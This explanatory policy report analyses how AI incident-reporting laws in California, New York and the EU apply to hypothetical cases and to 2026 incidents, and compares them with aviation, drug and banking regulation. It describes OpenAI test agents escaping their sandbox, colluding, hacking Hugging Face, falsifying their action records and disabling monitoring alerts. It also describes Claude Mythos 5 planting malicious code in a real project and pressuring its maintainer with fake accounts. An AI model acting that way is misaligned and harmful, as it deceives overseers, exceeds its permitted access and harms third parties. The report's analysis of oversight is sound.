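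In the second case, which is hypothetical, someone tells an agent to make money and leaves it running. The agent tricks 100,000 people into sending it an average of $20,000 each. Theft by false pretense is on the list, and nobody supervised the agent. Each fraud is far below the threshold, so the total passes it only if more than 50,000 of the frauds belong to the same incident.

Insurance cases give some help here, though they depend on the wording of the policy. In EOTT Energy v. Storebrand (1996), a California appeals court accepted that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could be one occurrence if they were part of an organized scheme. A single agent following a single instruction looks rather like such a scheme. New York's courts pay more attention to how close the events are in time and place, which makes 100,000 frauds across the country harder to combine. Courts in the two states could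 therefore reach different results from the same words. If thousands of unconnected criminals had used the model to commit the frauds over a year, the frauds would clearly not be a single incident in either state.

The EU has no billion-dollar threshold, but each incident must involve serious harm. A $20,000 loss might qualify because it could ruin some families. A signatory may report similar incidents together. If each victim had lost only $200, the Court of Justice might have to decide whether many small losses can add up to one serious harm.

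In the third case, a frontier model plans an attack on a city's water supply and directs another company's small model to break into the controls. The small model succeeds, and the attack seriously poisons 120 people. The frontier model's developer would have a weak argument that the small model carried out the cyberattack and the frontier model only gave instructions, because criminal law generally treats someone who directs a crime as guilty of it, and the other-software exclusion doesn't apply to a model that planned the attack. The argument would be stronger if the small model had directed the attack and tricked the frontier model into writing one harmless-looking script.

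New York's original text avoided the problem because the conduct could be any AI model's. Under the Code, the frontier model's developer would have two days to report if the disruption of the water supply was serious and irreversible. Otherwise it would have five days, the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the small model's developer had no model more capable than that one, none of these frontier rules would require it to report.

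In the last case, a hospital agent orders medicine. The model chooses the correct dose, but the deployer's software misplaces a decimal point and 80 patients receive ten times that amount. This isn't a catastrophic risk under the California or New York act, because the model didn't help with a weapon, commit a listed crime or evade control. The exclusion for other software would lead to the same result. The deployer doesn't have to report under either act, because a company that only builds on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

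Under the EU rules, the AI system has malfunctioned and seriously harmed people, but it's unclear whether the model's correct answer indirectly "led to" the harm. The signatory may not know at first whether its model or the software was at fault. If it reasonably suspects the model, it has to report within 15 days, and it can later identify the decimal point as the cause in its root cause analysis.

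A small change to the deployer's software can also bring a case within the American definition. Suppose a model tries to extort money from a supplier, and a person reviews each message. That review is meaningful human oversight. If the deployer removes the review step to save time, the same conduct can become one of the listed kinds, even though the model's developer has changed nothing.

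## How do the laws apply to the July 2026 attacks by AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also attacked a real software project that month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. SB 53 probably didn't require a report on either event, though OpenAI's case is less clear-cut than early press coverage suggested. The EU's Code of Practice probably required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. None of the laws clearly required anyone to test beforehand whether hundreds of agents would work together.

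### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and they used it to leave one another messages and eventually to reach the internet.

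*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The attacking agents seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

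Reports differ on how many models were involved. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg count of three. OpenAI's technical report, published about a month later, lists two: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released, and a more capable research prototype that did most of the work and "was not intended for release". The later count is probably more accurate, because OpenAI had by then reconstructed much of what the agents did.

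The incident's starting point is also unclear. OpenAI traces the behavior to May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the same service. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. Staff investigated after a security alert on 27 June but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. A regulator could treat these events as one incident or several. The choice makes no practical difference to whether SB 53's damage threshold is met, because nobody has estimated the losses at anywhere near a billion dollars.

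### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report it?

KQED reported that the law didn't apply because it covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason is right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. For example, OpenAI clearly lost control of the agents, but there are no reports of death or injury.

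The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, doesn't require an injury. The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI designed its test to make models attack particular programs inside the sandbox, not to make them deceive OpenAI or leave the sandbox, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

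It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which isn't obviously a form of monitoring. A regulator could reply that OpenAI relies on those records to learn what its agents did, so false entries undermine its monitoring whatever the agents' motive.

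The regulator would also have to show increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents carrying out a cyberattack for days without supervision would be fairly good evidence, since unsupervised cyberattacks are on the statute's list. OpenAI had a reasonable but not overwhelming argument for not reporting the attack.

A later disclosure fits the fourth kind better because the agents interfered with the monitoring itself. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's October report that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether the law requires the incident to be reported would still depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the incident increased catastrophic risk.

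The public might not know whether OpenAI filed a report with California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

### Would a required assessment have covered it?

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish a transparency report for the research prototype, because OpenAI hadn't deployed it. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the access is primarily for development or evaluation. OpenAI was using the prototype on its own computers and hadn't given any third party access to it.

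That makes the duty to address catastrophic risk from internal use the most relevant one. A run with tens of thousands of agents is use in any ordinary sense, although OpenAI could argue that testing is part of a model's development, which the definition of catastrophic risk lists separately from use. A company that left such runs out would be ignoring some of its riskiest work.

Even on that reading, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to examine the agents as a group. Testing them one at a time would have missed a lot, because Wijk and colleagues found that together the agents achieved things they couldn't have achieved alone. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments so that others could learn from the results. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

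Some of the danger also lay outside the models. The agents could find one another because OpenAI had given them a shared service and shared login details. According to OpenAI, the prototype had trained while agents could already use the earlier message board and reach the internet. Someone would have had to examine the company's computers and training runs, as well as the model, to find this risk in advance.

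### The same attack under EU and New York law

How the EU AI Act applies depends on which model did what. The prototype probably wasn't on the market, so the Act's duties for models didn't apply to it. OpenAI hadn't sold it, and a test run is hard to describe as essential to a service for others. The duties do apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI offered it in the EU as a model with systemic risk. Under the Code, a copy with its safeguards turned off is still a version of the same model.

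The attack probably triggered the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code doesn't define "serious", but breaking into another company's production system and stealing private code should qualify. OpenAI could object that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks and that the damage to Hugging Face's property wasn't serious. That argument would be hard for OpenAI to make because it signed the Code, which sets a deadline specifically for such breaches.

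GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack wouldn't remove OpenAI's duty to report it. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, as its technical report indicates, the first report was due by 25 July. The duty already applied, although the AI Office couldn't yet impose fines. If the prototype had been the only model to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack, even though it was the more dangerous model.

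The risk assessment required by the Code also matched the attacks more closely than SB 53's did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to consider cyberattacks, loss of control and the model's tendency to collude with other AI. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, which should include risks from a poorly isolated test. Still, OpenAI could have met the requirement to consider collusion without running several agents together.

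The AI Office's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it wasn't satisfied with the companies' public accounts.

New York's RAISE Act wasn't yet in force. If it had been, the outcome would have been as doubtful as in California, because the amended act uses the same four kinds of incident. The text the legislature passed in June 2025 would have fitted the attacks much better. Its definition of a safety incident included a frontier model autonomously doing something no user had requested, as well as a critical failure of technical controls. Either could qualify without an injury if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that wording.

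### Claude Mythos 5 and the British test

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and it found that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

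This was one model, but someone other than its developer was using it. Giving a government institute access mainly for evaluation isn't deployment under SB 53, although Anthropic may have deployed the same model by supplying it to customers. The test wasn't Anthropic's internal use either, so an outside evaluator's work doesn't fit neatly into either of SB 53's two main categories, deployment and internal use. A regulator could try to treat evaluation as part of development, but the definition of "deploy" refers to "developing or evaluating", which suggests that the two are different.

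SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Nobody was injured, and the fake accounts don't qualify as the fourth kind of incident, which requires deception of the developer, because they deceived a stranger. The institute itself had no duty to report because it isn't a frontier developer.

Under the EU Code, an event without serious harm isn't a serious incident, but it might be a near miss. If Mythos 5 was on the EU market, a near miss involving it could have required Anthropic to update its Model Report. An update would make sense, because the test revealed something about the model that could matter in customers' systems too.

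In the institute's replay of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, but when researchers questioned it separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful. A developer that assessed the model only by asking it questions could easily have missed the danger. The Code makes a realistic test more likely than SB 53 does, but realistic tests also have limits. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model treats the situation as real.

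### California sues under older laws

State officials reacted to the Hugging Face attack long before they went to court. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the attack on behalf of several states. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. It also says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which conflicts with OpenAI's account. The difference matters legally because a released model needs a transparency report. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

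California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither the title page nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53.

Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that the Unfair Competition Law is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play an indirect role. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. If those policies were in OpenAI's safety framework, the same conduct could also breach SB 53.

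The older laws have advantages. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for financial penalties. He also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI deployed the prototype, decide how many models took part or show that the harm crossed a threshold. His case is about the company's conduct, specifically that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

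The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The alert in June and the failure in July support that, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because a public nuisance has to affect the public and the break-in mainly affected one company. Bonta argues, however, that OpenAI's tests endanger anything connected to the internet. The complaint also mentions similar attacks on other targets and OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

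OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to Boone's report, he also pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

Four advocacy groups have brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute, but private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property. The groups cite other events, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Few such events would be reportable under SB 53 unless someone got hurt.

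### What did OpenAI have to disclose?

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from disclosures that no AI law required. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two of them, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference and the later technical report.

| Disclosure about the Hugging Face attack | Did a law require it? |
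|---|---|
| Public announcement, 21 July | No AI law did |
| Black Hat presentation, 5 August | No |
| OpenAI's technical report and the outside review, 26 August | No |
| Incident report to California | Probably not, but arguable |
| Incident report to the AI Office | Probably, because of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Answers to California's subpoenas | Yes, under the attorney general's general powers |

Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The complaint and the technical report also seem to disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but according to the technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. The order of events could affect when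 a reporting deadline begins.

The outside review was useful but limited. OpenAI chose the dates and questions and could remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, were unpaid apart from free use of its models, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they acknowledge that in some editorial decisions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

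Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticized the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* and the investigators' inability to query the prototype. One argued that a review couldn't be independent if future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and they wanted legislation to compel investigations of incidents that are severe enough.

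## What do aviation and medicine take as the unit of approval?

The American plane-crash investigators whom those commenters held up as an example work on aircraft that a regulator approved before they flew. None of the three AI laws requires such approval, so a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's permission. Regulators of aircraft and medicines do approve products in advance, so for decades they have had to decide what they are approving. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of a whole aircraft, including engines that already have their own approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug or device for particular uses. Both agencies require testing for interactions, and both have missed some that killed people.

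### Engines, aircraft and airlines

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate. An engine gets its own type certificate, but that doesn't entitle anyone to fly with it. According to the FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines*, the engine must then meet the installation requirements for the kind of aircraft it goes into, and the office certifying that aircraft decides whether it does.

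The engine maker must supply approved instructions for installing and operating the engine. The American rule, which the Brazilian aviation authority ANAC reproduces, requires these instructions to cover details such as where the engine attaches and how much load the mountings can take. FAA's *14 CFR part 25.901* (2022) requires the aircraft maker to follow the instructions and build the installation so that it stays safe between inspections.

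An airline needs a separate certificate to operate, which covers matters such as training and maintenance. The type certificate doesn't address the danger of a careless airline flying a well-designed aircraft.

### One in a billion

Section 1309 of the airworthiness standards (14 CFR 25.1309) is the main rule on how an airliner's systems fail together. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one accepted way to meet it. The maker lists the ways each function could fail, rates how bad each failure would be for the whole airplane, and shows that worse failures are rarer.

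| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10^-3 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10^-9 |

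A single fault, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic failure. The maker has to assume that any one part will fail and then consider what else could fail on the same flight.

Suppose an airplane would crash only if two sensors failed in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of a crash in any hour is 10^-5 x 10^-5 = 10^-10, within the limit of 10^-9. But if ice blocks both sensors together once every ten million hours, the probability is at least 10^-7, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for common causes of failure, such as the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems.

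The figure of 10^-9 comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. It wanted Concorde to do better, so it required the combined rate of all such faults to stay below 10^-7 per flight hour. Checking the total for every aircraft was impractical, so the authority assumed at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10^-9. The limit for a single failure is therefore a share of a limit for the whole airplane. The EU's Code of Practice has nothing similar for a developer's models taken together.

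When systems have few, simple connections, the FAA accepts a series of separate assessments that account for failures at the connections. Separate assessments are not enough when the connections are more complex, because several minor or major failures can combine into a hazardous or catastrophic one.

### When an aircraft changes

Manufacturers rarely design a product from scratch. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) cites a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with many changes to existing designs.

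In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new type certificate only if a change is "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation" of the product is needed. Otherwise the maker can amend the existing certificate, but *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* requires "the change and areas affected by the change" to meet current standards. There are exceptions for changes that aren't significant, for unaffected parts, and for cases where the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety.

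A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The Code has a similar trigger for updating a Model Report. But in aviation the FAA decides whether the change is significant, and the maker can't put the changed design into service until the FAA approves it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a type it had first certified in 1967. The new version had larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

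On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases one of the two angle sensors gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule on changed products, but the rule didn't require them to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft.

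The angle sensor is the clearest example. Boeing hadn't changed it from the previous 737, and adding MCAS didn't affect how it worked, so it was neither a change nor an area affected by one. But the sensor affected MCAS, and the rule had no category for that. JATR members recommended adding "areas affecting a change" as a category.

JATR found no safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had revised documents from the older 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds without updating its safety assessment. Boeing's engineers thought high speed was the critical case, and they didn't regard MCAS as new because a military tanker already had a version of it.

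Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered a single "worst case" for the angle sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated this case catastrophic, so it saw no reason to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore missed how dangerous a false reading from one sensor had become. An evaluator who tests an AI model only in the most extreme scenario could similarly miss dangers in less extreme ones.

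The tests with pilots were also too narrow. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor failure that might cause this. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to diagnose several problems at once.

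JATR describes an assumption that a pilot would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second:

4 x 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

A pilot could manage that. But the first automatic movement on the Lion Air flight lasted about 10 seconds, and more than 20 others followed in the six minutes before the crash. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one.

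These assumptions determined how strict the safety requirements were. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", so the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply. JATR also questioned the arithmetic for an MCAS failure that Boeing rated "hazardous". The limit on the probability of such a failure was 10^-7, but Boeing multiplied the failure's probability by 10^-3, its figure for how often the airplane would be in the relevant range of flight conditions. The system itself could then have a failure probability as high as 10^-4.

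Boeing was the only organisation that could see the whole design. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work, eventually including the safety documents on MCAS, to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. An approval requirement therefore provides less assurance if the regulator learns about the product piecemeal.

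### What changed after the crashes

The FAA's review of the 737 MAX (2021) lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first safety issues. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and normally activates only once per event. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of specialists who evaluated the redesign. The NTSB made seven recommendations and called for better ways to check manufacturers' assumptions about pilots.

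The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out an instruction in Congress's 2020 certification reform law that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. In August 2024 the FAA also revised its system safety rules, including those on flight controls and engine installation. JATR had urged the FAA to speed up changes that a working group recommended in 2001.

Another reform concerns safety management systems, which are organisation-wide processes for finding and controlling hazards. Airlines already had to have one, and FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extends the requirement to more operators and to certain manufacturers. Aviation regulators now examine the manufacturer as well as its product, much as the AI laws require large developers to have a safety framework.

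As of August 2026, however, the rule on changed products still referred to "the change and areas affected by the change", without the phrase that would have covered the angle sensor. The FAA can ask for more than this wording requires.

### A medicine is approved for a use

The FDA approves a drug for the uses and doses on its label. Semaglutide has one approval for treating diabetes, under the name Ozempic, and another for weight loss at a higher dose, under the name Wegovy. The company had to test each use, even though the molecule is the same. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote it for those uses.

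People often take several drugs, and a drug that is safe alone can be deadly when taken with another. The body normally broke down terfenadine, a popular hay-fever medicine, almost at once. But some common antibiotics and antifungal drugs blocked the enzyme responsible, so terfenadine built up in the blood and could fatally disturb the heartbeat. Its maker took it off the American market in 1998.

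Nobody could test every combination. If there are 1,500 drugs, the number of pairs is:

1,500 x 1,499 / 2 = 1,124,250

A small number of liver enzymes break down a large share of drugs. M12, a guideline that regulators and drug companies agreed on in 2024 through the International Council for Harmonisation, relies on this. Laboratory tests normally cover seven of these enzymes, along with several proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells. The results determine which studies the company needs to do in people.

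If one enzyme accounts for at least 25% of a new drug's elimination from the body, the company usually gives volunteers the drug together with a strong blocker of that enzyme. It must also find out whether the new drug itself blocks enzymes that other drugs need. M12 has a simple screening ratio for this:

R = C / K

C is the highest concentration of the drug in the blood, not counting drug bound to proteins, and K measures how much of the drug is needed to block the enzyme. If R, which is C divided by K, is below 0.02, the company can normally rule out a problem in the liver. If C is 0.05 and K is 1, in the same units, R is 0.05, so the company has to investigate further with either a more detailed computer model or a study in people.

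The usual study of whether a new drug blocks the enzyme CYP3A uses midazolam, a sedative broken down mainly by that enzyme. If the new drug triples people's exposure to midazolam, it counts as a "moderate" blocker. Its label can then warn about other drugs that depend on CYP3A, including many that nobody tested with it, so studies with a few standard drugs can cover hundreds of others.

M12 deals only with how drugs change each other's levels in the body. Two sedatives taken together can stop someone's breathing without changing each other's levels. The standard studies also mostly test drugs in pairs, while many older patients take five or more. The manufacturer never sees a particular patient's full list of drugs, though a doctor or pharmacist may if the patient remembers them all.

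The FDA treats some combinations as products in their own right, such as a stent coated with a drug or an injector pen sold with the drug inside. It calls these "combination products". The part of the agency that leads the review depends on which component has the main intended effect. The company must show that the components are safe together, so approval of each component is not always enough. Products sold separately can also count as a combination product if their labels require people to use them together.

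### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Medical devices change more often than drugs, especially if they contain software. Many moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the maker shows that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in the intended use.

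A device's maker decides for itself whether a change requires a new submission and keeps a record of the decision, much as a signatory of the Code does. But in guidance from 2017, the FDA tells makers to compare the changed device with the version it last cleared. A series of small changes can therefore require a submission, even if none would alone.

That still suits AI badly, because a company may want to retrain a model every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices became final in December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. A plan should have three parts:

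- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and how users will receive the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

For software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, the plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 95% of cases in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could release a version that meets both conditions without another submission, but the plan wouldn't cover a version that finds only 93% of cases. It also wouldn't cover training the software to detect cancer, because that is a different intended use.

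The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the maker can rely on it, whereas SB 53 lets the developer set the test for whether a model is "substantially modified."

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Product | Who can see the whole system? | Who must test interactions? | What makes the tests feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The aircraft maker; the regulator sees what it receives | The aircraft maker | A fixed design and measured failure rates |
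| Drug | Perhaps the patient's doctor or pharmacist | The drug's maker | A few shared enzymes and standard test drugs |
| AI-enabled medical device | The device maker, up to the connection with other equipment | The device maker | A narrow intended use with measurable results |
| AI model with systemic risk, under the Code | The company that builds the AI system, if anyone | The model's developer, for foreseeable tools and systemic risks | Tools and set-ups that many customers share |

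AI most obviously resembles aviation in its supply chain. A model goes into an agent much as an engine goes into an aircraft, and the information that the AI Act makes a model developer pass on resembles an engine's installation instructions. Aviation regulators can certify an engine separately because the aircraft maker is responsible for the whole aircraft, and must follow the instructions and then prove that the installed engine is safe. But a company that builds an ordinary purchasing agent has no matching duty under the AI Act.

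A general-purpose model also has no fixed intended use, almost by definition. The X-ray software has a clear pass mark because it does one task. A developer could set a pass mark for how much a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack, and many do something like this, but there is no single score for safety across everything customers might ask a model to do.

There is also no bounded list of likely combinations. Models have no known equivalent of the seven enzymes, because they can affect one another through any text, code or tool that passes between them. A regulator could still borrow the idea of standard partners and require every developer to test with, for example, a chosen browser, a payment tool and a few widely used agents. This would miss unusual combinations, as drug studies do, but it would be far better than testing each model alone.

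Aviation's failure probabilities are the hardest part to apply to AI, and a figure like 10^-9 for an AI model would be false precision today. Engineers can measure how fast a sensor wears out, but an attacker looks for an input that makes a model fail and then reuses it. Copies of a model also share the same weakness, so running more of them does not make their failures independent.

Some of these differences result partly from regulation. An aircraft has a fixed design partly because its certificate forbids unapproved changes, and a drug has stated uses because the law requires a label. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) for FDA-style oversight of foundation models, with checks before release and the burden of proof on developers. A law could, for example, approve a model only for use with certain tools. That would make testing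 easier, but it would rule out much of what people buy general-purpose models for, and it would be very hard to enforce once anyone could download the model.

Type certification is less useful for handling interactions between products from different makers. Boeing doesn't have to test its airliners against every Airbus they might meet, because air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and large airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment built to a common standard. If two airliners are on a collision course, their equipment exchanges signals and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Code only suggests such protocols for AI agents.

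## How do finance and nuclear safety handle risk from several units together?

Two banks that own the same bonds can fail together, as can two reactors on the same stretch of coast. Regulators in both fields began by assessing each bank or reactor alone, then added ways of assessing several together after the financial crisis of 2008 and the Fukushima accident of 2011. Finance has gone further, requiring the most important banks to hold extra capital because of the damage their failure would do to others. Most nuclear regulators still set their numerical limits separately for each reactor.

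### How three sound banks can fail together

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could absorb its own losses. A bank pays for its assets partly with debt, such as deposits, and partly with capital, the owners' money, which takes losses first. Supervisors set a minimum ratio of capital to assets.

Suppose banks A, B and C each have 100 billion euros of assets, including 40 billion of the same mortgage bonds, and 6 billion of capital. The minimum ratio is 5%, so all three pass. Then A loses 2 billion on bad loans, which leaves it with 4 billion of capital and 98 billion of assets, a ratio of 4.1%. With 4 billion of capital, the most it can own is:

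4 / 0.05 = 80 billion

A therefore sells 18 billion of bonds and uses the money to repay debt. A supervisor who tested A, B and C separately, at today's bond prices, would conclude that each could cope with the loss.

But selling that many bonds lowers their price. Suppose that each 18 billion of sales lowers it by 5% and, for simplicity, that the seller still gets the old price. B and C each lose 2 billion on their 40 billion of bonds, which leaves them in the same position A was in before it sold. So each of them also sells 18 billion, and the price falls by another 10%. B and C each lose 2 billion more on the bonds they have left, and their ratio drops to 2.6%. A has only about 0.8 billion of capital left.

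The original loss was 2 billion, but the three banks have now lost about 13 billion in total, and all three need to sell again. Economists call this a fire sale. B and C never made a bad loan, and A's sale wouldn't have hurt them if they had owned different bonds.

### Scoring a bank by the damage its failure would do

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, gives banks a yearly score. According to its *Global systemically important banks*, the score measures the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. It covers the whole banking group, including foreign subsidiaries. In finance, "systemic" refers to trouble that spreads from one firm to others, whereas the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

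The five categories count for 20% each and contain 13 indicators in total. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. The last column of the table uses an invented bank from the Basel Committee's 2019 version of the standard, which had 12 indicators.

| Category | What the indicators measure | Example score |
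|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities issued | 208 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and, since 2021, trading volume | 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and trading securities | 392 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 62.5 |

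The average is 282.5, which rounds to 283. The bank's substitutability score would have been 837, but the Committee caps that category at 500 because it found that the category had more influence than intended. A bank above 130 points is a global systemically important bank, and every further 100 points moves it up a bucket. At 283, the example bank is in the second bucket and must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets.

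This method depends on data that banks might prefer to keep private. The 75 largest banks must submit their figures to national supervisors, as must any bank that was on the previous year's list or that a supervisor has added. Banks with exposures above 200 billion euros must also publish their figures. The Committee publishes the totals and thresholds, so a bank can work out how buying a rival would change its score.

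The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes the resulting list every November. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) explains that these banks must also hold enough debt that can absorb losses if they fail, plan for an orderly failure, and meet higher expectations for how they combine risk data.

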